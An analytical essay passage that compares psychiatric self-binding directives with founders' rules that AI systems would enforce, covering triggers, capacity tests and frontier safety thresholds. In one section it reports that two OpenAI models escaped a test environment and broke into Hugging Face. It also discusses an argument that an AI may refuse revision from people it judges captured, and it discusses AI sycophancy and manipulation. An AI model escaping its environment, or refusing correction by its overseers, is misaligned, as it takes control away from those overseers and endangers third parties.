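Of the four, capture by a small group has the best historical record. In March 1933 the Reichstag voted 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it. The police had already arrested many of the Communist deputies, and stormtroopers stood in the building during the vote. Arrests of legislators, closed courts and cancelled elections are easy to see and rare in healthy politics, though Britain held no general election between 1935 and 1945.

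Advanced AI might make these signs less useful, because a group with good enough surveillance and lie detection might never have to arrest legislators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI is already used for video surveillance and is being tested for lie detection, and that some developments that help a group concentrate power would also help it lock in its views.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) uses the story of Odysseus to defend a rule against capture. It argues that an AI system should generally accept revision but may refuse when its surroundings have "predictably captured" the person asking for it. The argument depends on the word "predictably", and P's capture by mania is predictable because it has happened so often. If founders have no comparable record and name no signs, their AI could treat any reformer as captured, including one trying to remove a small group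 that had taken power at the founding. Even in a real coup, most successors would still have sound judgment, so it would make sense for AI systems to refuse the plotters' orders while everyone else kept the power to change the rule.

Mass manipulation by AI is the hardest episode to identify. There is no established case of AI systems talking an entire public out of its considered views. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion outside its capability thresholds, partly by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigns, but its later *Frontier Governance Framework* includes harmful manipulation among its risk tiers. An investigator could look for networks of fake accounts, or for instructions to a chatbot to favour one side. But the vote would look the same whether AI had tricked the public into abandoning the founders' rule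 or the public had thought carefully and decided against it. The trigger would therefore have to be the manipulator's conduct. If it were the change of opinion, the founders would be treating disagreement with them as the symptom, much like the "basic rejecting attitude" in the Dutch directive.

Some founders have had experience to draw on. The politicians who wrote West Germany's Basic Law had seen a democracy voted out of existence, so they let the Federal Constitutional Court ban parties that set out to abolish the democratic order. As in Gergel and Owen's model, a suspicion is only enough to start a process. In 2017 the court found that the far-right NPD did want to abolish that order, but refused to ban it because it had no realistic prospect of succeeding. The drafters had only one collapse to learn from, far fewer than P's roughly twenty episodes.

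### Triggers that AI developers and lawmakers use now

AI companies already write triggers into their safety policies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls them if-then commitments. For example, if a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, then it must tighten security, restrict access and monitor use.

Unlike a Ulysses clause, which depends on the state of a person's judgement, these commitments depend on what a model can do. A powerful model is a reason for people to take more care, but it isn't evidence that they have lost the ability to decide. Founders therefore could not use a capability threshold to show that their successors' objections should not count. The thresholds are more useful for testing how well anyone can define a trigger in advance.

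The table gives examples of defined triggers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the legal triggers, which are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. OpenAI's triggers are in its *Preparedness Framework*, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes those of G42, an Abu Dhabi company.

| Source of the trigger | What sets it off | What follows |
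|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ operations | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk |
| US Executive Order 14110 (since revoked) | Training with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer reports to the government |
| OpenAI, "High" for cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale, for instance by automating them against reasonably well-defended targets | OpenAI reduces the risk sufficiently before release |
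| OpenAI, "Critical" for cybersecurity | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | OpenAI also needs safeguards during development |
| G42 | The model reaches a threshold for biological threats or cyberattacks | G42 must already have set protections in place, and pauses development if it cannot reach the required security level |

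Like the Dutch list of signs, the computation thresholds are easy to check but measure something that only tends to accompany the danger. Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in ability. That is tolerable when crossing a threshold leads to a report or a presumption, but it would be much less tolerable if crossing it took a decision away from someone.

Thresholds that describe the danger itself are harder to apply. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" from cyberattacks, and Anterola and colleagues try to turn wording like this into numbers. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. The harm due to AI is the total with AI minus the total without it. The method is sound, but the inputs are poor. The estimate they use for the cost of cybercrime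 without AI is about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so a large increase could go unnoticed. For biological risks, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a number.

Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is more precise. One way to meet it is for progress to be twice as fast as both the rate the company would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without much help from AI, provided that AI is plausibly the main cause. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Because progress compounds, a field that used to improve ninefold in a year would have to improve 81-fold. The definition is clear, but someone still has to estimate what progress would have been without AI.

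In July 2026, a dispute arose over the wording of OpenAI's policy after two of the company's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has …* that several outside experts thought the models had reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, conceded that the wording was open to interpretation. To reach this level, a model must exploit flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether the flaws in this case were severe enough. OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked whether the models met the standard.

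The company acted sooner with its next model, Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It continued testing but paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that, after the break-in and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. According to *Path to Astra*, further tests had convinced the company by 1 September that Astra met the threshold. It released the model two days later with stronger protections, which *Safety overview* (2026) describes.

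This is close to the order of events in Gergel and Owen's model. An early sign led to precautions and an assessment, and the assessment determined what came next. OpenAI could act before proving that the threshold had been crossed, which is sensible when tests take weeks. But the company both interpreted the signs and made the assessment. The essay *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects to this arrangement for another OpenAI threshold, and adds that OpenAI never defines which protections would meet the Critical standard.

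### How often the alarm would be right

Even an accurate trigger can give mostly false alarms when true episodes are rare. For example, a hypothetical trigger might fire in 90% of true episodes and 10% of other situations. If half of 1,000 situations are true episodes, it fires correctly 450 times and wrongly 50 times, so 90% of its alarms are right. If only 2% are true episodes, it fires correctly 18 times and wrongly 98 times, so about 16% of its alarms are right.

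P's case is nearer to the first. He has a long record of relapses, and his family would not report him for irritability alone if he otherwise seemed himself. A founders' clause would probably be nearer to the second, because it would apply to a whole society for a very long time, and most challenges to an old rule come from people who simply disagree with it. Nobody knows the true proportion. A real trigger would probably be less accurate than the invented one. With the error rates of the psychosis score, 62% of alarms would be right if half the situations were true episodes, and about 3% if one in fifty were. People who want to seize power can also read the list of signs and avoid showing them.

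Following every alarm with a second assessment helps a good deal. In the case where 2% are true episodes, assessors with the same error rates as the trigger would confirm about 16 of the 18 correct alarms and about 10 of the 98 false ones, so about 62% of the confirmed alarms would be right. This assumes that the assessors' mistakes are independent of the trigger's. In Gergel and Owen's model they partly aren't, because the assessors have to take the patient's list into account, and a list that misleads the team could mislead them too. Founders who used two AI systems from one company, the first to raise alarms and the second to check them, would have the same problem.

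Even after the second check, more than a third of the confirmed alarms would be false. That might be acceptable if a confirmed alarm delayed a law by a month, but it would not be if the alarm took away a parliament's power to change the rule.

### Dangers that nobody listed

Founders may reply that these requirements are impossible to meet, because nobody can foresee every way in which a society might lose its judgement. Anthropic acknowledges a similar but narrower problem in its policy, where it says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers make a strong case that their systems are safe, and accepts that they may have very different ideas of a good case. Founders could similarly write an open-ended rule for any period in which successors' judgement is "seriously impaired". That would cover every episode,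 but it would leave the real decision to whoever interpreted the phrase.

Patients deal with the problem by binding themselves in one respect only. P has also had a severe depressive episode, but his list covers only mania, so if he becomes depressed again or gets pneumonia, his doctors will treat him under the ordinary rules. Even during a manic episode, Gergel and Owen would let clinicians depart from the treatment he approved if new clinical information justified it. Longer lists are a poor solution because too many detailed rules can make self-binding less empowering for patients, as Berghmans and van der Zanden (2012) warn in *Choosing to limit choice*, an article on the Dutch law.

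Founders could write a clause that was just as narrow. For example, if a government arrested members of the legislature or cancelled an election, AI systems would refuse its orders to use force until a court had ruled. The clause would apply to nothing else, and successors would have to handle unforeseen dangers themselves, as people always have. A forecast of bad judgement cannot justify the broader rule some founders will want, one that holds whatever happens, because that rule would also bind successors whose judgement was good.

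## Overriding only those who have lost capacity

However clear P's warning signs are, Gergel and Owen would let his doctors override his refusal only if he has lost capacity. Founders would struggle to meet this condition, because most successors who object to a rule will be as able to decide about it as the founders were. The argument has four steps:

1. Doctors may override a refusal under a Ulysses clause because the patient has lost the capacity to make it.
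2. Successors who reject a founders' rule usually have the capacity to decide about it.
3. A rule that binds them anyway therefore resembles a capacity-insensitive clause.
4. Many ethicists reject capacity-insensitive clauses, even though the patient signed for herself.

If this is right, founders cannot defend a lock-in by comparing it to the Ulysses clauses that most people find acceptable. The claims about patients come from the psychiatric literature. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron has argued something close to the claim about successors, but he was writing about constitutions, and applying his argument to AI is an extrapolation. A founder could respond that successors will lack capacity, or that it is sometimes acceptable to bind people who have it.

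### How often patients lose capacity

The evidence that patients lose capacity is strongest for people admitted with mania, 97% of whom had impaired capacity in the study that Gergel and Owen cite. The figure is lower for bipolar admissions in general, manic or not. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients* reports that clinicians found a lack of capacity in 160 of the 232 bipolar admissions with a recorded assessment (69%). Only about 12% of bipolar admissions had one, and clinicians may have chosen the patients whose capacity they already doubted.

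Most psychiatric patients can decide about their own treatment. According to *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients*, the median study of mixed psychiatric patients found that 29% lacked this capacity. A diagnosis alone is therefore weak evidence of incapacity. Incapacity is also usually temporary. *The capacity of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions* describes British research in which 83% of inpatients who lacked capacity at admission had regained it after a month of treatment.

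A founder who predicts that successors will lack capacity has no comparable evidence. Assessors examined each of these patients about a particular decision and saw most of them recover. They also found that many patients could decide, so the assessment did more than confirm the diagnosis.

### What people with bipolar disorder think

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* reports the full results of the survey distributed by the charity Bipolar UK. The 82% of respondents who endorsed the clauses mostly did so because illness distorts their thinking. Only 58 of these 463 people mentioned practical benefits such as lower risk, which the researchers found striking because mental health law where the respondents lived relied on risk rather than capacity. One respondent already gave staff permission to detain them if necessary, and wrote that this "gives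 back the power to me".

The 82% does not show support for clauses that ignore capacity. The survey asked whether a care plan should hold even if the person no longer agrees with it "during an episode of illness". It did not ask about someone who is ill but can still decide. The researchers think most respondents assumed the clause would apply only after the person lost capacity, and they describe the model that ignores capacity as the most controversial.

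The 38 respondents who defended their thinking when unwell claimed only that it could be valid, not that they would pass a capacity assessment. Most of them rejected the clauses, but five were ambivalent and seven endorsed them. One who rejected the clauses said that mania made them happy and productive and helped them move their life on. Another wrote, "Even when I'm mad, I'm still a human". These people can decline to sign a voluntary clause, but a founders' rule would bind everyone, including those with good reason to think that the prediction of bad judgement does not apply to them.

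The survey has clear weaknesses. Bipolar UK emailed 20,134 people on its mailing list, and only 5.6% completed a questionnaire. Respondents were mostly white British, female and well educated. The question also began by telling them that some people think self-binding is a good idea, which may have encouraged agreement. But many supporters had experienced force themselves. About a third of respondents had been compulsorily detained, including 36% of those who endorsed the clauses and 25% of those who rejected them.

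The UN Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities objects to capacity tests altogether. It calls mental capacity "contingent on social and political contexts" and wants governments to abolish involuntary treatment. This seems to go too far for severe mania, since many patients say they lose the ability to decide. The committee's suspicion would be much more reasonable for a capacity test applied to a whole generation, because its designers would have a stake in the result.

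### Mill's exception for slavery contracts

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill makes the classic argument against binding someone who can still decide. He holds that others should respect a person's voluntary choices in matters that concern only that person, partly for the sake of liberty and partly because people usually know what suits them. A voluntary choice is therefore evidence that the person finds the result desirable, or at least bearable.

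Neither reason supports enforcing a contract to become a slave. Enforcing it would not respect the signer's liberty, because signing gives up all later use of it, and his staying in slavery is no evidence that it suits him, because he can't leave. Mill adds that the same reasons apply far more widely, although ordinary life constantly requires people to accept smaller limits on their freedom. He doubts that any agreement, except perhaps one about money, should leave a person no liberty to withdraw.

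Mill's argument hardly affects a capacity-sensitive clause. In another example, he says that if we see someone about to cross an unsafe bridge, we should normally only warn him, but he makes an exception for people who are delirious or too agitated to think. Doctors who treat P after he has lost capacity are in roughly the same position as someone who stops a delirious person from crossing the bridge.

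The Dutch woman's directive is a harder case because it could take away real liberty while she was still able to decide. But six weeks in hospital is far less severe than slavery, and she could change the directive afterwards. Mill's argument is stronger the more future liberty a clause takes away and the longer it does so. A permanent rule enforced by AI would take away all future liberty on the matter it covers, and successors would not have made even one free choice to accept it.

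### Binding people who can still decide

Some philosophers nevertheless defend clauses that bind patients who have capacity. They point out that capacity comes in degrees. A woman in the early stages of mania may just pass an assessment, yet be much less able to judge her situation than when she signed. Under a strict threshold, her weaker judgement prevails because it is the current one. These philosophers also argue that her doctors should consider how her life will go over time, since she will have to repay the debts and face her colleagues next month. On their view, respecting her autonomy means letting her shape that future, which may require overriding what she wants today.

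Defenders add that the clause protects what matters most to the patient and restricts her only briefly, and that she can cancel it once she is well. They also argue that doctors who do nothing are still responsible, since letting someone come to harm can be as wrong as causing it. This is a good case for someone like P, who has asked doctors not to wait until he has lost all control.

It is weaker for patients who keep their capacity. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* (Lundahl, Helgesson and Juth, 2020) discusses people who come to psychiatric emergency units in Stockholm and agree to admission only if it is compulsory, because they fear they will otherwise act on suicidal impulses. These patients have capacity when they make the request and probably keep it afterwards. In the inpatient study mentioned above, clinicians found that patients lacked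 capacity in only 16 of 55 assessed admissions for personality disorders.

Lundahl and colleagues argue that force can harm a patient's autonomy even if she asked for it in advance. If she changes her mind, staff will have to restrain or medicate someone who can decide for herself. If her past wishes always override her present ones, she risks becoming "a prisoner of her previous self". Lundahl and colleagues reject the reply that staff would be serving her authentic wishes, because nobody can reliably tell which of two conflicting wishes is authentic. Observers tend to pick the one with the better consequences and call it authentic.

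Lundahl and colleagues also doubt that the treatment works. English clinical guidelines warn that staff who take over decisions from patients with this disorder may weaken the patients' already limited ability to look after themselves. Lundahl and colleagues conclude that doctors should not use force when they are seriously unsure whether the patient lacks capacity or whether she will benefit. They take no position on other diagnoses, though they allow that the clauses might suit patients with mania.

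Kane (2017), in *Ulysses in the United Kingdom*, criticises even Gergel and Owen's more cautious model for judging capacity partly by the individual's history. Kane argues that a mistake could create a double standard or lead doctors to enforce a directive without justification. Suppose two men refuse treatment in the same words and with equally good reasons. The assessors accept the refusal of the man they don't know, but decide that the other lacks capacity because he is talking about philosophy, as he did in earlier episodes. Gergel and Owen could reply that his history is relevant evidence about his present state, as it would be for any illness. This is convincing only if the history is long and the signs are specific to him.

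Kane would instead justify the clauses by an individual's "risk to self". That might help a patient such as P get treatment earlier, but it would do little to support founders' comparison. A founder who argues that a rule is necessary because the alternative is too dangerous is no longer claiming that successors will be unable to judge, and successors would be entitled to review the evidence about the danger.

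The other arguments for binding capable patients do not help founders much either. One is that capacity comes in degrees, but later generations will usually know more than the founders did about what AI does to a society. Another is that the person who will live with the consequences should be able to shape them, but that person is the successor. A permanent rule is also neither short nor cancellable. The guidelines' warning about patients seems relevant too, since people who are never allowed to decide an important question get no practice at deciding it.

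### Disagreement without impairment

Politicians have long described constitutions as protection against a kind of collective madness. *Ulysses Rebound* (Rothwell, 2025) quotes the American senator John Potter Stockton, who said in 1871 that constitutions are chains men put on "in their sane moments" to protect themselves from their own "frenzy". Stockton was arguing against the Ku Klux Klan Act, which gave the federal government powers to suppress racial terror in the South. The Act's supporters thought they were responding sensibly to a wave of murders.

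Waldron thinks it is a mistake to compare constitutional precommitment to the story of Ulysses. According to Rothwell, he has written that anyone who does so "is an idiot". *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, by the philosopher János Kis, explains Waldron's reasons more fully. Ulysses is one man who will be lucid at one time and bewitched at another, while a democracy consists of many people who disagree in good faith all the time. When a later majority rejects an earlier majority's decision, the distribution of opinion has changed. That gives nobody grounds to treat the earlier opinion as what the people really think and the later one as a symptom.

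For example, suppose a country votes 60 to 40 for a permanent ban on AI systems owning property, and forty years later its citizens oppose the ban by 60 to 40. This could happen with hardly anyone changing their mind, because many supporters of the ban have died and younger people see the matter differently. In that case, no one has gone from judging well to judging badly.

Waldron accepts that whole societies sometimes panic, but he points out that panics pass, so a mandatory delay would deal with them and still leave the final decision to the majority. He also dislikes the assumption that majorities are waiting for a chance to oppress minorities, and would rather assume that citizens try to be just. He separately objects that judges must interpret their instructions, whereas Ulysses' crew only had to follow theirs.

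Some disagreements deserve less respect than others. Estlund (2000), responding to Waldron, gives the examples of a citizen who rejects a proposal because it would give too much power to the fairies, and one who rejects anything that would not make him king. Founders could reasonably ignore successors like these. But Estlund says very little about what makes other disagreements reasonable, and a dispute over whether AI systems should own property is much harder to dismiss.

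### Kis's reply

Kis accepts that later citizens may be perfectly rational but denies that this settles whether anyone may bind them. Waldron assumes that precommitment requires a cognitive asymmetry between two states of mind. Kis replaces that requirement with what he calls epistemic asymmetry, which exists when one procedure is more likely than the available alternatives to produce correct decisions. Citizens could have good reason to commit themselves to the better procedure even if none of them ever becomes irrational.

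His example is the choice between referendums and an elected parliament. Condorcet's jury theorem seems to favour referendums, since they include the most voters. If voters choose independently between a right and a wrong answer, and each has a 55% chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters will be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 will be right more than 99.9% of the time.

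Kis disputes the theorem's assumption that voters stay equally well informed as their number grows. Learning about a complicated issue takes time, and in an electorate of millions, one person's vote has almost no chance of deciding the result, so it is rational for most people to remain fairly ignorant. Random mistakes would cancel out, but some mistakes lean in one direction. For example, people who don't notice all the taxes they pay tend to underestimate what public services cost, so they ask for more spending than they would if they knew the full cost. If such a bias lowers each voter's chance of being right to 45%, a majority of 1,001 voters will be right less than 0.1% of the time.

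Members of parliament have the time and money to study an issue, and their votes are much more likely to matter than a citizen's vote in a referendum. They can hold structured debates, and needing votes gives them a reason to listen to groups outside their own circle. Kis concludes that a parliament will usually decide better than a referendum. He also uses parliaments to argue against Waldron, who supports elected legislatures. If disagreement were enough to rule out binding the people, Kis argues, it would also rule out parliaments, because representatives make decisions that many citizens disagree with. He hopes that a similar argument can justify judicial review, the power of courts to strike down laws.

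In *Constitutions as Living Trees: An Idiot Defends*, Waluchow (2005) argues that responsible people know that evidence conflicts, that important concepts are vague, and that their own background affects how they see things. They might therefore welcome a review of their decisions by others who are less affected by these difficulties, even if they don't think of citizens as predators.

This is probably the founders' best reply, because it lets them drop the implausible claim that their successors will be unable to judge. But it supports a different kind of rule from the assembly's permanent ban on AI property and legal rights. Kis defends procedures that make good decisions more likely, whatever those decisions turn out to be, whereas the ban is itself a particular decision.

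Founders might try to answer this point by giving future decisions to an AI system that reasons better than any parliament. If it did reason better, Kis's argument would count in its favour, provided that citizens still ultimately controlled their officials and that decisions treated citizens as equals, as he requires. But if successors later developed a more reliable procedure, they would have the same reason to adopt it that the founders had for choosing theirs, and a rule that prevented them from switching would undermine its own justification.

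### Whether a whole society can lose capacity

A founder might still insist that some future society will be unable to decide, but it is not obvious what this would mean. Jon Elster, who did much to develop the theory of self-binding, suggested in 1979 that regular elections were a way for voters to protect themselves from their own impulsiveness. He later called this a mistake and warned that concepts for studying individuals can be very misleading when applied to groups.

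The parts of individual capacity have rough social equivalents. Citizens cannot understand a decision if the government falsifies the relevant statistics. They cannot weigh it together if the police arrest anyone who argues for one side, or express a choice if nobody counts the votes honestly. On this view, which extrapolates from the psychiatric test, a society loses capacity when the institutions it needs for a decision stop working. An investigator could check for this failure without knowing which way people want to decide.

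However, even a society in this condition is very different from P during a manic episode. A country with rigged elections still contains millions of people with good judgement, whereas no part of P can make decisions about his treatment while he lacks capacity. The obvious remedy is to restore honest elections, and a founders' rule that kept overriding those people would make their situation worse.

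### Persuasion and dependence

Even if advanced AI persuaded people on a very large scale, a change of opinion after talking to a chatbot would not show that someone had lost capacity, because teachers and newspapers also change people's opinions. An experiment on lost capacity would have to test more than whether participants agreed with the chatbot. Researchers could tell participants how the chatbot had been instructed, give them the best argument on the other side, and see whether they could still assess it. If they could, the chatbot would have influenced their opinion without damaging their ability to form one.

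Flattery may be as much of a problem as persuasion. *Architectural Wisdom* describes how AI models can become sycophantic when developers train them on human ratings, because people tend to reward agreement. Someone whose assistant always agrees with them will run into fewer objections, which could affect any of their opinions, including support for the founders' rule. Founders therefore have no reason to suppose that AI has influenced only the successors who reject the rule.

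Dependence is different, because people may rely on AI that isn't trying to change their minds. The law in England and Wales does not treat a person as unable to decide until others have taken all practicable steps to help. Someone who decides well with an interpreter has capacity, and by the same reasoning, so does a public that decides well with AI advice. The danger is that most people might come to rely on a few systems with the same bias and have no other way to check what they hear. The problem would then be a lack of independent advice, which an unchangeable rule would not supply.

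In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) explain why it is hard to say when influence is illegitimate. In their model, an AI system's actions can change a person's preferences. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this, so he rates the first exposure at minus 100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates every later exposure at plus 100. If the interaction lasts more than two rounds, a system that maximises Bob's approval at each moment does best by showing him conspiracy theories every time.

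Using Bob's original preferences throughout works if the system learned them before he encountered any conspiracy theories. If he already believed in them by then, the system would keep showing him conspiracy theories even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". A founders' rule carries the same risk, because an AI system that preserves the founders' values will also preserve the effects of any manipulation or prejudice that shaped them.

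We also cannot tell from the numbers whether the change in Bob was bad. The same numbers could describe a man who hates his first ten piano lessons and later can't imagine life without music. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own example, where the influence may seem welcome if the story changes but the mathematics stays the same. They compare eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI system should serve, and find that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be of much use.

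### A changed mind and a captured one

Two imaginary votes on the assembly's ban on AI property show what else an investigator would need to know. Both take place sixty years after the assembly adopted the ban, and in both, 58% of voters want to lift it.

Before one of the votes, the country debates the question for three years. Supporters want AI systems to hold money in trust so that the systems can compensate people they harm. Opponents warn that the systems will gradually buy up the economy, and publish studies of towns where human investors did something similar. Both sides use AI to prepare their arguments, and anyone can find the other side's work. Many voters who change their minds can explain why and name the opposing argument that worries them most.

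Before the other vote, most people get their news from assistants supplied by one company, which expects to profit if the ban ends. The company has secretly instructed the assistants to leave out reports of AI fraud and to exaggerate how many of the user's friends support the change. Voters in this country are just as intelligent and may explain their reasons just as fluently. But they cannot weigh evidence that the company has hidden, and many might reconsider if they learned about it.

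If a journalist exposes the company, it would be sensible to suspend the result, publish the missing reports and vote again six months later. Some voters will probably switch back. Others will read the reports and still want to lift the ban. The company's manipulation may have started them thinking, but they now have their own reasons. If they are still a majority, the ban should end. This is close to Waldron's remedy for a panic, since the delay gives people time to think and leaves the decision with them.

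The case for AI enforcement is stronger if the company controls the assistants so completely that news of the manipulation never reaches the voters. Founders could then have a good reason for a rule under which AI systems refuse to carry out the result until people can see the hidden evidence and vote again. Like a capacity-sensitive clause, the rule would apply only while voters were unable to decide properly. It would have to end as soon as they could, even if they then rejected everything else the founders believed about AI.

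## Independent assessment, and how it works in practice

Someone has to decide whether a patient can still refuse treatment, or whether a company has hidden so much from voters that they should vote again. For patients, the law takes this decision at least partly away from the people who treat or live with them. That guards against abuse, but outsiders need time to assess the patient and often know the patient least.

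### Who has to agree before doctors override a patient

In England and Wales, two doctors, usually psychiatrists, and a specialist social worker must agree that admission is necessary before a hospital can detain someone like P. He can't bind them in advance. Under existing law, he can at most write a document that asks for this assessment when his signs appear, and the three assessors can take it into account.

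Under Dutch law, a judge decides whether a patient receives compulsory care. Nauta and Meynen (2025) describe the usual route in *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands*. A public prosecutor opens the case and appoints a medical director, a psychiatrist at a mental health institution who handles the legal side. The medical director appoints an independent psychiatrist, who examines the patient and reports on the symptoms, the likely diagnosis, the risk of serious harm and the care that would reduce it. A care manager drafts a treatment plan, and the medical director checks that it meets the legal requirements. The prosecutor then petitions a civil judge, who decides whether the care is necessary, likely to work and proportionate. In an emergency, the mayor can authorise temporary compulsory care.

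Compulsory care under a self-binding directive also needs legal authorisation, which can take more than four weeks. In the studies of early warning signs described earlier, the time from the first signs to a manic or hypomanic episode averaged between 7 and 30 days. A patient who wrote a directive to get help early may therefore be fully manic before the judge rules. A nurse practitioner told van Melle and colleagues about a patient whose authorisation should have taken three days but took longer, even though everyone, including the court, agreed that care had to start at once.

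Van Melle and colleagues support a shorter procedure. The patient's trusted relative or friend and the treating psychiatrist would apply together, and a judge would hear the patient and decide within 24 hours. This seems a good compromise, because the people who know the patient apply and someone else decides. Nauta and Meynen note that critics have called the present law a "bureaucratic monster", and that it has not yet reduced coercion, one of its central goals.

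### What independence protects against

The psychiatrist who helped P write his clause may want to find that it applies, either because she predicted a relapse and wants to be right or because she is tired of arguing with him. A hospital that is short of beds has a reason to find that the clause does not apply. An assessor with nothing to gain from either answer is less likely to be swayed by such motives.

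Having several assessors does not help much if they all make the same mistake. *Advance statements in mental healthcare* (Lasalvia, Patuzzo et al., 2023) reports that Black people in England are detained at disproportionately higher rates than white British people. Requiring three people to agree has not closed this gap, though prejudice among assessors may explain only part of it.

Independent assessors can also know too little about the patient. Van Melle and colleagues interviewed a patient whose sister had phoned the clinical team to warn that the patient was getting ill. The team replied that they had seen the patient the day before and nothing was wrong. Within a few weeks it was clear that the sister, who had been there during an earlier episode, was right. The people who know a patient best often have the most at stake, so a procedure that excludes them loses much of the evidence.

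### How reliably assessors agree about capacity

Researchers usually measure agreement between assessors with a statistic called Cohen's kappa. It is 1 if two assessors always agree, and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Reliability of mental capacity assessments in psychiatric in-patients*, Cairns, Maddock and colleagues (2005) had two interviewers separately assess 55 patients recently admitted to a London psychiatric hospital. The interviews were one to seven days apart and combined a standard set of questions with an ordinary clinical conversation. One interviewer found that 24 patients lacked capacity, and the other found 25. With those totals, the interviewers would agree on about 51% of patients by chance. They agreed on 91%, so kappa was (0.91 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.82.

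This is a very good result, especially since a patient's condition can change within a week. But for five of the 55 patients, the verdict depended on which interviewer they met.

Agreement is much lower when assessors use different methods. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 37 papers, which used 29 different assessment tools. In five studies where the assessors used the same interview, the median kappa was 0.81. In six studies that compared a formal assessment with a clinician's view, it was 0.45, and the clinicians always found fewer patients lacking capacity. The second figure is probably closer to what P would face, because psychiatrists usually judge capacity from their evaluation and experience, as *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* points out. If his assessors also tend to find capacity where a formal interview would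 not, they will leave him untreated for longer, which is what he complains about.

Cairns and colleagues also asked four senior clinicians to judge the patients from transcripts, and then discussed the cases that had divided them. Most of the disagreement was about how much inconsistency to tolerate. A patient might say that his tablets keep him well, and ten minutes later say he has never been ill. A lenient assessor takes the first remark as a sign that he can appreciate his situation, while a strict one takes the change as a sign that he can't. There is also no settled view about how much ability to require. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found that 22 of 41 publications on the subject supported requiring greater ability for riskier decisions. Two careful assessors could therefore reach opposite verdicts even if they agreed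 about everything the patient said.

The clinicians also thought they had probably been more willing to find capacity in patients who accepted treatment. This bias is especially worrying for Ulysses clauses, because the assessment matters most when the patient refuses treatment.

High agreement does not show that assessors are right. When the senior clinicians had only the transcripts, their average kappa with the interviewer was 0.60. It rose to 0.84 for a second set of interviews with the same patients, for which the clinicians also had a summary of about 200 words on each patient's history and risks. Practice may explain some of the increase. The summaries may have helped the clinicians understand the patients, as Gergel and Owen would expect, or may have given them all the same preconception, as Kane fears. Kappa measures only agreement, so it cannot show which explanation is correct,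 and *End-of-Life Decision-Making Capacity in Older People With Serious Mental Illness* notes that there is no gold standard to check the assessments against.

The study also provides little evidence about early mania. Cairns and colleagues approached 127 patients, of whom 39 refused and 10 were too disturbed or unable to consent. Only seven of the 55 who completed both interviews had bipolar disorder, and all of them were already in hospital. P wants someone to assess him at home, in the first week of an episode, when the answer is likely to be least clear.

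### What happens to directives in a crisis

Few people write a Ulysses clause. Dutch completion rates have stayed very low, and despite considerable effort van Melle and colleagues could interview only seven patients who had one. *The Content of Psychiatric Advance Directives* (2022) reports that few patients complete ordinary psychiatric directives either, although many are interested. One of the Dutch patients was shocked to learn that the option had existed for years before anyone mentioned it to her. Another said psychiatrists complain that the documents are a lot of work and don't always succeed.

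Some directives fail because staff don't learn of them in time. A Dutch patient had asked for medication immediately on any admission, but the outpatient team told the ward about her directive only a week after she arrived. In other cases, staff have the directive but do not follow it. One man had asked for biperiden instead of antipsychotic drugs. Doctors normally use biperiden for the side effects of antipsychotics, and his doctors probably refused because it would not have treated his psychosis. He concluded that they were saving money, and told van Melle and colleagues that after twenty years he was done with psychiatrists. If someone had explained the problem when he wrote the directive, he might at least have known what to expect.

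A psychiatrist also warned that a patient can go from "zero to one hundred" so quickly that staff have to use emergency powers anyway. Hospitals also run out of beds, and a psychosis may take a different form from the one the patient planned for.

When staff do follow a directive, it can help a great deal. A psychologist described a woman whose directive asked for medication as soon as possible. In her earlier episodes, waiting for the legal steps before medication could double both her hospital stay and her recovery time. Her directive shortened the wait. A policy expert added that some patients never need the compulsory part, because having a directive gives them enough peace of mind to continue treatment at home.

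The United States has had psychiatric advance directives for more than thirty years, with a much less formal procedure than the Dutch one. A clinician activates a directive by recording that the patient lacks capacity, often without a court hearing. Health systems that ignore directives risk losing federal insurance payments, but investigators usually look into a case only if the patient complains. Few patients have a directive, so staff often don't think to look for one. The simpler procedure has therefore not been enough to bring directives into routine use.

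### Trials that count admission as a failure

Trials have tested a milder alternative, the joint crisis plan. The patient and the treating team write it together, with help from a mental health professional outside the team. It lists warning signs, preferred treatments and people to contact, but does not authorise force.

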